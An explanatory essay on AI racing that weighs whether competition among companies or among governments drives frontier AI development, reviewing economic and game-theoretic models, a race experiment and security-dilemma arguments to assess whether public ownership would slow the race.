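# Companies or Governments: Which Rivalry Drives the AI Race, and What Public Ownership Would Change

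## What an AI race is, and what it means to ask who drives it

A few companies, most in the United States and some in China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These frontier companies work fast, and people who think the pace is dangerous usually blame a rivalry. Some blame inter-firm rivalry, the competition among companies for customers, capital, staff and the lead in AI. Others blame inter-state rivalry, the competition among governments, above all those in Washington and Beijing, for military, economic or symbolic advantage.

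The disagreement bears on who should own AI developers. If rivalry between companies drives the race, a single public owner might slow it. If rivalry between governments drives it, public ownership might only turn a commercial contest into one between states, like the arms and space races of the Cold War.

### What counts as a race

An AI race is a contest in which developers go faster, or spend less on safety, than they would if no rival could overtake them. Speed alone does not show that there is a race. A company with no competitors might still hurry because it wants revenue sooner or because its managers expect AI to cure diseases. For this reason, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which presents an economic model, separates a developer's impatience from the effect of competition.

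*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing more narrowly, as having the main aim of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) before others do. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. The race must also have a finish line, which the paper places at a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. By this definition, the paper concluded in 2025 that no AGI race was under way, because governments invested little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many developers let anyone download their models.

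Under the broader definition, a company that drops a month of testing because a competitor is about to release a model is racing, even if AGI is not at stake and there is no finish line. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a similarly broad definition that counts both developers and "state-like actors" as possible contestants. This breadth is useful here because a definition built around world domination would partly assume that the contestants who matter are states.

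Safety testing slows AI development because it takes time, staff and computing power that a developer could put into the next model. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how this can lead one company to cut safety spending to gain speed, and its competitors to follow, until even the winner gains little.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call the simplest version of this problem a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the payoffs below to illustrate the case for racing, which they later argue against. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

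| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, so racing is A's dominant strategy, and B can reason the same way. So even if neither is reckless or badly informed, both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

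The result depends on the prize, which is what a contestant gains by arriving first instead of second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing overrate the prize, because a rival can steal a leader's model or sabotage its data centers. They therefore cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They also set the payoff to 1 when both race, to reflect the added risk of catastrophe. They conclude that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy.

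That is strictly correct, but the change is smaller than it sounds. If B holds back, A now gets 3 whether or not it races, and if B races, A still does better by racing (1 against 0), so racing never leaves A worse off. The game changes substantially only if the payoff for racing alone falls below 3, say to 2.5. A then does best by matching B, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. Much of their practical case rests on such expectations, because a country that races may convince its opponent that it has to race too.

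There is some experimental evidence that people respond to rivals this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people up and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

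Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference, though the researchers had expected it to. Players' general taste for risk made no detectable difference either. The best predictor was the opponent's last move. After an opponent made an unsafe choice, the odds of an unsafe reply nearly doubled. Players who had fallen behind also chose unsafe development more often, though this effect was statistically weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns in exploratory analysis, after their planned hypotheses had failed, and paid volunteers in a short game are very different from company boards or defense ministries. Still, the finding fits the definition of a race, because players responded more to their rival than to the danger.

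A and B could stand for OpenAI and Anthropic, or for the United States and China. The table is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which pair matters more. The two cases differ in practice because a government can impose a common speed limit on all the companies in its territory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that such regulation is much harder beyond a state's borders.

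### The contestants in late 2026

In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had joined them. At the end of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the American group, and Meta and xAI also compete. In China, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu now compete alongside DeepSeek.

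The two governments mostly leave the building of frontier models to these companies, but they decide who may buy advanced chips, choose whether to write rules, and buy AI for their armed forces. The Trump administration says openly that it wants global dominance in AI. China's main national plan, the AI+ Initiative, covers the use of AI across industry and does not mention AGI.

When OpenAI and DeepSeek compete for users, they are engaged in inter-firm rivalry across a border, even if newspapers report it as America against China. It becomes inter-state rivalry when governments act on it. The two kinds of rivalry also strengthen each other. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American companies have promoted the story of a race with China while asking for lighter regulation.

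### Three ways to ask which rivalry is the main engine

Someone who calls one rivalry the main engine of the race may be answering any of these questions:

- Which rivalry, if it alone ended, would slow development most?
- Whose moves do the contestants answer?
- Which rivalry would take over if the other one ended?

The three questions call for different evidence. Release dates, internal memos and public statements can show whose moves a company is responding to. Nobody can observe what would happen if a rivalry ended, so answering the other two questions takes models, comparisons with past races, and a good deal of judgment.

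A made-up example shows how the answers can differ. Companies A and B are in the same country and equally advanced. C, a government laboratory in another country, is six months behind, and the two governments distrust each other. A and B would each like to spend twelve months on safety work before releasing a new model, but each spends only one because the other would otherwise release first.

Suppose A and B merge. The merged company can now take almost six months before C catches up. If instead the governments settle their quarrel and C drops out, A and B remain separate and still take only one month. Ending the company rivalry would therefore slow development more, and A and B already watch only each other, so the answer to both of those questions is companies. After the merger, however, fear of C would keep the merged company from taking its full twelve months, so the rivalry that would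 take over is the one between governments.

In a variant of this example, the home government pays for most of A's and B's data centers because it fears C. A and B still watch and respond only to each other. But if the government stopped fearing C, it would stop paying, and development might slow more than it would after any merger. Ending the rivalry between states would therefore matter most in this case.

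Some of the published disagreement about what drives the AI race is between claims that could both be right. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China as a justification. That is mainly a claim about whose moves the competitors are responding to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that, so a slowdown inside the United States would probably not be enough. That is a claim about which rivalry would take over if American companies slowed down.

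Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, but they think an American push to get there first could provoke China into racing. A rivalry can therefore come to drive the race even if it did not exist beforehand.

Amodei (2026) points to both rivalries in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He calls for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, and blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom. He also defends building AI at all, partly by arguing that abstaining would leave it to authoritarian powers.

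### The argument for public ownership, premise by premise

The case that public ownership would calm the race runs as follows:

1. Rivalry among companies drives the race.
2. Public ownership removes that rivalry.
3. No rivalry of equal force takes its place.
4. So public ownership dampens the race.

The argument works only if "drives" in the first premise means that development would slow if company rivalry ended. Evidence that companies watch each other closely supports that claim but does not prove it, as the example of the government-funded data centers shows.

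The second premise is true only within limits. A government can take over only companies within its jurisdiction, so an American takeover would not include DeepSeek or Alibaba. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging Western developers, also observes that teams within a single project might still race each other.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, where the word "equal" matters because the conclusion still holds if a new rivalry only partly replaces the old one. In the example, the rivalry with C took over after the merger, but time for safety work still rose from one month to nearly six. If the merger frightens C's government into closing the gap, that gain shrinks and may disappear.

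Both intuitions appeared in an early exchange on an online forum. One participant, who said they knew little about the subject, proposed that the US government ban private companies from building AGI, encourage other countries to do the same, and hire the displaced researchers into one agency. They argued that the agency could spend more time making AGI safe because it would have fewer competitors to fear. Another participant replied that nationalization could make nations race harder, and that nations might race with more hostility than companies do, perhaps to the point of violence. This participant added that nationalization could also bring in more money, since the federal government spent about $6 trillion a year and Google's parent company about $0.2 trillion. They also thought the government cared less about the gravest risks from AI than the leading companies did and knew less about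 them.

The first participant still expected less racing overall, especially if the government presented the agency as a project for all humanity, open to talented people from every country. The second replied that the US government's most prominent message about AI was that it wanted to stay ahead of China, and that rival states might sabotage each other's projects, as the United States and Israel had sabotaged Iran's nuclear program.

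Neither participant doubted that a merger would reduce racing among companies, but they disagreed about the third premise and about how a government would behave once in charge. The point about money has since weakened, as the second participant expected, because the frontier companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars between them. A contest between states could be slower than today's and still be worse if it made war more likely.

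### Ownership, control and regulation

Public ownership means that a state, several states or a public body owns AI developers in whole or in part. Nationalization is one route to it, in which a state takes companies into its own ownership. People often use both terms loosely, for arrangements that work quite differently. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. It helps to ask three things about any arrangement:

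- Ownership: who holds the shares, receives the profits and appoints the directors?
- Control: who decides which models to train, when to release them and who may use them?
- Regulation: what limits does the law set on developers who otherwise decide for themselves?

A government can gain control of AI development without owning AI companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a state project that monopolized the necessary computing power could in effect ban frontier training everywhere else without nationalizing any company. Soft nationalization is growing state control over companies that remain privately owned. Other terms cover both ownership and regulation. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a position paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, uses "public AI" both for publicly owned and operated computing infrastructure and models and for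 utility-style regulation.

These differences affect the second premise. A state could buy every share in two AI companies and still let them compete for customers and staff. It could also end most of their rivalry without owning either, by ordering a merger or imposing a common rule. Forethought makes a similar point against merging Western developers, arguing that good regulation might temper the racing between them anyway. An advocate of public ownership therefore has to show that it would do better than both the present race and well-regulated private companies. National regulation shares one weakness with national ownership, since neither an American law nor an American takeover of OpenAI would bind Alibaba.

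## How rivalry among companies makes them hurry

The argument for public ownership assumes that companies hurry because of one another. Long before anyone built a large AI model, economists worked out why they might do so by studying patent races, in which several firms look for the same invention and only the first to find it gets the patent.

### Patent races

*Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several identical firms that each decide at the start how much to spend on research. A firm that spends more is likely to succeed sooner, though luck decides the exact date. The first to succeed takes the prize and the others get nothing. Each firm weighs its spending against its own chance of winning, and ignores that when it wins, it often takes the prize from a rival that would have succeeded a little later. That part of its gain is only a transfer between firms, so a planner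 who ran all of them would spend less.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Two firms compete for an invention worth $18 million to the winner, and both discount future money at 10 percent a year. A firm that spends $1 million has roughly a 10 percent chance of success in any year, and it must quadruple its spending to double that chance. A planner running both firms would spend $1 million on each and expect the invention after five years on average. As rivals, the firms spend $2.1 million each, and the invention arrives after about three and a half years on average. Together they expect to make $9.2 million after costs, compared with $10 million under the planner.

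Loury found that when more firms join a race to invent something, each spends less because its chance of winning falls. The invention still arrives sooner because more firms are trying. He also found that too many firms enter such races.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) built a similar model. In both models, a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of success, so no firm can pull ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, argued that this is why such models predict hard competition until the end. If firms can build up a lead, the race can slow, because a follower may give up even when its chance is almost as good as the leader's, unless it has some way to jump ahead.

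Hurrying is not always a mistake. *Invention and Innovation Under Alternative Market Structures*, by Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert, compares innovation under a planned economy, a monopoly and competition for patents, for technologies that affect the use of natural resources. The monopolist innovates too slowly, while competition for patents can make progress too fast. In these models, the worst result of haste is wasted money, whereas in models of AI races haste also endangers everyone.

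### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI among *n* teams. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c − s* builds AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

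Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount *d*, two things change:

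- Its chance of winning rises by *d/µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains *d* × *se/µ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it *d/n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, they choose full safety. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the risk is 80 percent. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI risky, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same.

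Full enmity is probably too strong an assumption for companies, since few executives would consider a competitor's success as bad as a catastrophe. If enmity falls to one half in a race between two teams, both take full precautions and the risk disappears, but with five teams the risk only falls to 60 percent. The results depend heavily on *µ*, which measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking, and nobody has measured it for AI.

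### Whether it helps to know how rivals are doing

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. In the same case, with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent for two teams and from 80 to 83 percent for five when each team knows its own capability. The risk is the same if teams also know each other's capabilities.

When every team's capability is public, the leader knows how much safety it can maintain and still win. At full enmity, its safety level equals its lead over the second team. The lead averages one third with two teams and one sixth with five, because the top two of five are usually closer together.

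More teams mean more danger, with one exception. Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters far more than risk-taking. With *µ* = 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. It falls because only weak teams take risks in this situation, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, corrected the finding about information. In the earlier model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. The new model also allows less decisive races, in which a small lead raises the chance of winning only a little. Public information has two opposite effects. Rivals who learn they are close together cut safety, while rivals who learn they are far apart feel less pressure to do so. Public information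 is more dangerous than private information only when small leads decide the race. In less decisive races, the second effect is larger, so openness reduces the danger.

For AI companies, the value of openness depends on whether a lead of a few months determines who dominates the market. If customers can easily switch to a later and better model, such a lead probably does not.

### Racing at a loss

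Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, looked at how companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, they put more of it into speed, and both the pace and the risk rise. Beyond a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them.

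Dziuda explained in an account published by UChicago Harris (2026) that a company dropping out of the race would still suffer from a catastrophe somebody else caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while building it as fast as they can. The same pressure also gives them a selfish reason to want regulation, because a rule that binds everyone frees each company from having to keep up.

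Extra resources always speed up the race, and they also raise the risk of catastrophe if the number of companies is above the same critical number. With fewer companies, they lower the risk, because companies that expect to gain from AGI put part of the extra resources into safety.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan tried to quantify the effect of rivalry. Gan's model covers a "takeoff", the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. Each devotes 5 percent to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

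Safety knowledge grows over time, so a slower company knows more when it reaches each dangerous level of capability. But it also spends longer exposed to the dangers of its existing models. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge usually outweighs the added exposure, so delay reduces the total risk. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three.

Arriving a month earlier benefits a company in two ways. It gets its money sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent of its payoff. It also has a better chance of winning the prize, which here is commercial leadership, and that is worth another 2.5 percent. Together this makes 2.75 percent. On the other side is the extra danger, but the company counts only the third of it that falls on itself. It therefore keeps speeding up until each month saved adds three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, to the hazard. (The hazard is the danger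 of catastrophe added up over the takeoff. When it is small, it is about the same as the probability.)

Gan calls this figure the hurdle, because a racing company would accept another month of delay only if it cut the hazard by at least that much. It has three parts:

- Discounting, or the wish to have money sooner, supplies 0.25 percent a month.
- The hazard externality supplies 0.50. This is the part of the danger created by a company's speed that falls on others, and that the company therefore ignores.
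- The contest for the prize supplies 7.5.

For *N* companies, the hurdle is *r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, with the three parts in the same order. Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value (one half), and *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075 a month, which gives a company that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals a 55 percent chance of winning.

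A common rule limits the speed of every contestant, so all three companies slow down together. Their odds of winning don't change, and as a group they take all of the danger into account. Only discounting remains, so the hurdle falls to 0.25 percent. The table shows the results with both forces, with only one, and with neither.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
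|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Under the common rule, companies almost stop working on capability, yet the takeoff is less than four times as long, because the computing power they own keeps doubling every six months and even a tiny share of it eventually supports a lot of capability work. The rule is the best one for the companies but not necessarily for society, since it leaves out what customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. If the rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most a year, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

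### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured either. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, and sets the strength of the contest to match. The 7.5 percent is therefore the part that discounting and the hazard externality don't explain. If companies were hurrying because they thought the danger was small, or because they feared a foreign government, this method would still attribute their haste to the contest.

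The contest's share of the blame also depends on the order in which Gan removes the two forces, and on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is. These are the shares of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The order of removal matters because the two forces multiply each other. If a company counts only a third of the danger, the danger must be three times as large to offset any gain from speed, including the gain from the contest. Removing the contest first therefore also removes most of the harm done by the hazard externality, and removing the externality first likewise removes most of the harm done by the contest. So it would be misleading to say that the contest causes 91 percent of the problem.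 At the lower risk, the hazard externality matters slightly more on average.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to make companies spend more than half their computing power on capability, even without a contest. Gan notes that AI researchers in surveys give a median risk of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous than the average case. Still, company leaders with similar views might go just as fast with no prize for coming first.

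### More companies, open research and lone restraint

In the same model, two companies face a hurdle of 5.0 percent a month, three face 8.3 percent and four face 10.6 percent. The takeoff shortens from 28 months to 18 and then to about 15, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent to 75 percent and then 81 percent. With each added company, the others count a smaller share of the danger and have one more rival to take the prize from.

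These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many companies there are. If each company instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as the number of companies grows. In the cases Gan calculated, with up to five companies, the total risk still rose.

Open-source research has a surprisingly large effect in the model. If every company published its capability findings immediately, no company could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also move all of them forward, so a company could no longer gain time for itself while leaving most of the danger to others. Companies would slow down to the pace of the common rule without being forced to.

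This would require perfect spillover, meaning that everything a leader learns passes to those behind it. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, which restores their head start. Gan's model also doesn't account for published findings reaching foreign rivals. The result is more useful for explaining why secrecy makes racing worthwhile than for predicting what today's open models will do.

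If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. The company that slows gives up most of its chance at the prize, while the other two still compete with each other.

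UChicago Harris reported a more hopeful result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals should slow down when one company credibly commits to caution. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what else they stand to earn, and by speeding up if it is small. Restraint can therefore spread in both papers, but they differ on how much one company can count on it.

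Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. If it led every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the extra safety would make each month of delay less valuable. The companies would then race harder and put all the remaining 75 percent into capability. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, but only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

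### When companies would slow down unaided

The companies in Gan's model choose one speed and keep it, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish a breach. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can see each other's progress and change speed at any moment. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is lower than the companies' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the leading company stays at or below the safety level, but once it goes above, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits.

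A company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. Racing, as opposed to keeping pace with safety, adds 1 − *g* to a company's speed. In the simplest version, disaster strikes at a constant rate whenever capability is ahead of safety. What the companies do then depends on that rate:

- If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they race. The extra growth in profit when both race is worth more to them than the danger, so they would race even if they could agree on a speed.
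- If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or pace themselves. Both do better if both hold back, but neither wants to hold back while the other races.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last and all-out racing cannot, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

For example, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between these cutoffs, the game is like the version of the earlier table in which A does best by matching B, so it is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

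The threat of a race can then keep both companies from racing. Each holds back as long as the other does, and if either speeds up, both race from then on. This fails when safety is already far behind, because the leader would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up, and so keeps racing.

Secrecy makes such restraint harder to maintain. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a company that speeds up in private can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the rival notices soon enough. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to report on unreleased models. This information would reduce the danger by letting companies check whether a rival is keeping its word, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader uses information to judge how much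 safety it can cut.

The companies in this model care only about their own profits and agree on how great the danger is. If they also cared about harm to others, they would be more willing to slow down. If one thought the danger was small, it might race when the other would prefer to hold back.

### Racing in the laboratory

All of these models assume that players calculate their best move. In the race experiment described earlier, published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han instead observed how people played. They recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing for technological supremacy and could see the opponent's moves, progress and accumulated risk.

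A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Players also earned points in every round. Against a safe opponent, a player earned 2.4 points for unsafe development and 1 for safe development. Against an unsafe opponent, a player earned 2 points for unsafe development and 0.6 for safe development. A player who had a setback lost all the points earned in the race.

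Players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. In the 90 percent group, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round would lose everything nine times out of ten.

The title *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* overstates the paper's evidence. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but mainly when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. This pattern was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). A simpler version, which did not account for the players' previous choices, showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction.

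The danger in this experiment fell only on the player who created it, so there was no hazard externality. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the contest alone, though incompletely. Unsafe development earned more in every round whatever the opponent did, so some players would probably have chosen it even without a rival, but the experiment cannot show how many because nobody played without an opponent.

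## How rivalry among governments makes them hurry

Governments, unlike companies, have no authority above them that could order all of them to slow down. Political scientists call this lack of a common ruler anarchy, and many trace arms races to it.

### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) writes that when a state arms to protect itself, it usually makes other states less safe, unlike a householder whose window bars alarm only burglars. The other states then arm too. This problem, called the security dilemma, can leave all of them worse off, even if none wanted more than it already had.

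The British navy is one of Jervis's examples. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary complained that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were right that Germany built its navy against them, but often forgot that their own navy could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

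He thinks the strongest driver of the dilemma is how much a state would lose by holding back while its rival does not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what others do. Americans who opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country could tolerate the Soviet Union getting ahead for a while. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. People today have much the same disagreement about how much a short lead in AI matters.

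The dilemma is milder when defense is easier than attack, and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A state that only wants to be safe can build fortresses on its border, and its neighbors can see that fortresses can't be used to invade them. If it buys tanks instead, its neighbors learn nothing about its intentions, because an aggressor would buy tanks too. A cautious neighbor then has to assume that the state plans to attack.

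AI is more like the tanks. In their contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI often work in exactly the same way. A data center that helps design drugs could also search for weaknesses in another country's power grid, and an inspector who counted its chips would not know which it was doing. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead.

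A government that expects a rival to gain a lasting advantage may also consider attacking first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would risk war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, especially while many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall's group considers an attack more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks such fears exaggerate what AI can do. He argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal or block every missile, so a country that came second could still deter an invasion. If he is right, losing the race is less dangerous and governments have less reason to hurry. Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that leaders' beliefs matter more than the truth, because leaders may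 act on a mistaken fear.

Two other contributors disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks haste makes developers cut corners. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, but the security dilemma gives each side a reason to hide its progress.

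### A game with two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organization RAND, reduce the problem to a small game. Two countries each choose between baseline development and accelerated development, which puts speed ahead of safety. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

- The country that reaches AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*.
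- If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*.
- If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* when AGI arrives. This covers accidents, misuse, loss of control and conflict between the powers.

Suppose the rival stays at the baseline. A country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and it costs *c*. So the country accelerates if

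(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If the rival accelerates, the country bears *c* whatever it does. Accelerating too brings its chance of winning back from *x* to 0.5 without further loss, so it always accelerates in reply.

With invented values of *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 60, or 12. The table shows each country's expected payoff when the shared cost is below 12 and when it is above.

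| | Shared cost of 8 | Shared cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 70 each | 70 each |
| Only one accelerates | 74 for it, 50 for the other | 62 for it, 38 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 62 each | 50 each |

If the penalty for accelerating is 8, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries accelerate and get 62, although they would get 70 if both stayed at the baseline. If the penalty is 20, a country does best at the baseline when it trusts its rival to stay there too, but it still accelerates if it expects the rival to.

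The outcome also depends on the prize, *A* − *B*. If the second country could copy enough to get 80 instead of 40, the gain from accelerating would fall to 4, and even a shared cost of 8 would make restraint possible. A low *x* makes restraint harder, because the faster country is then almost certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large chance of victory.

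Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the danger alike. If the governments disagreed, the one that saw less danger could start a race by itself in this game. For example, if one thought the cost was 8 and the other thought it was 20, the first would accelerate whatever the second did, and the second would then have to follow.

The game probably overstates how readily a government would join a race that a rival had started. In the game, a second country adds no danger by accelerating, because the first has already created all of it. If accelerating added more than 12 to the second country's own expected losses, it would do better to hold back. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption of no added danger among those that later work could change.

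### What repetition changes

Governments can revise their choices, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries play in rounds. In each round there is a chance *p* that AGI does not arrive and the game continues. Both countries could agree to stay at the baseline under the threat that if either breaks the agreement, both accelerate permanently. Fudenberg and Koh's model uses the same threat.

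If the shared cost is 8 and we ignore any income before AGI arrives, a country that keeps the agreement expects a payoff of 70. A country that breaks it expects 74 if AGI arrives in that round and 62 if it doesn't, because the rival then accelerates too. If *p* is the chance that the rival can respond before AGI arrives, the expected payoff from breaking the agreement is 74 − 12*p*, which is less than 70 when *p* is above one third. So the threat of a race can deter a country from breaking the agreement if its rival has a better than one in three chance to respond in time.

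The benefits countries get during development can affect whether their agreement holds. If baseline development brings large benefits, countries have more to lose from a race. If accelerated development brings larger ones, because new products and military uses arrive sooner, the agreement is harder to keep. In either case, secrecy weakens the threat of a race, as it does between companies.

### When a follower gambles

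The two countries in the RAND game are equals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines what happens when one is behind. In its model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology, and in each period they can wait or deploy it. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −*e*, where *e* is again enmity, between 0 and 1.

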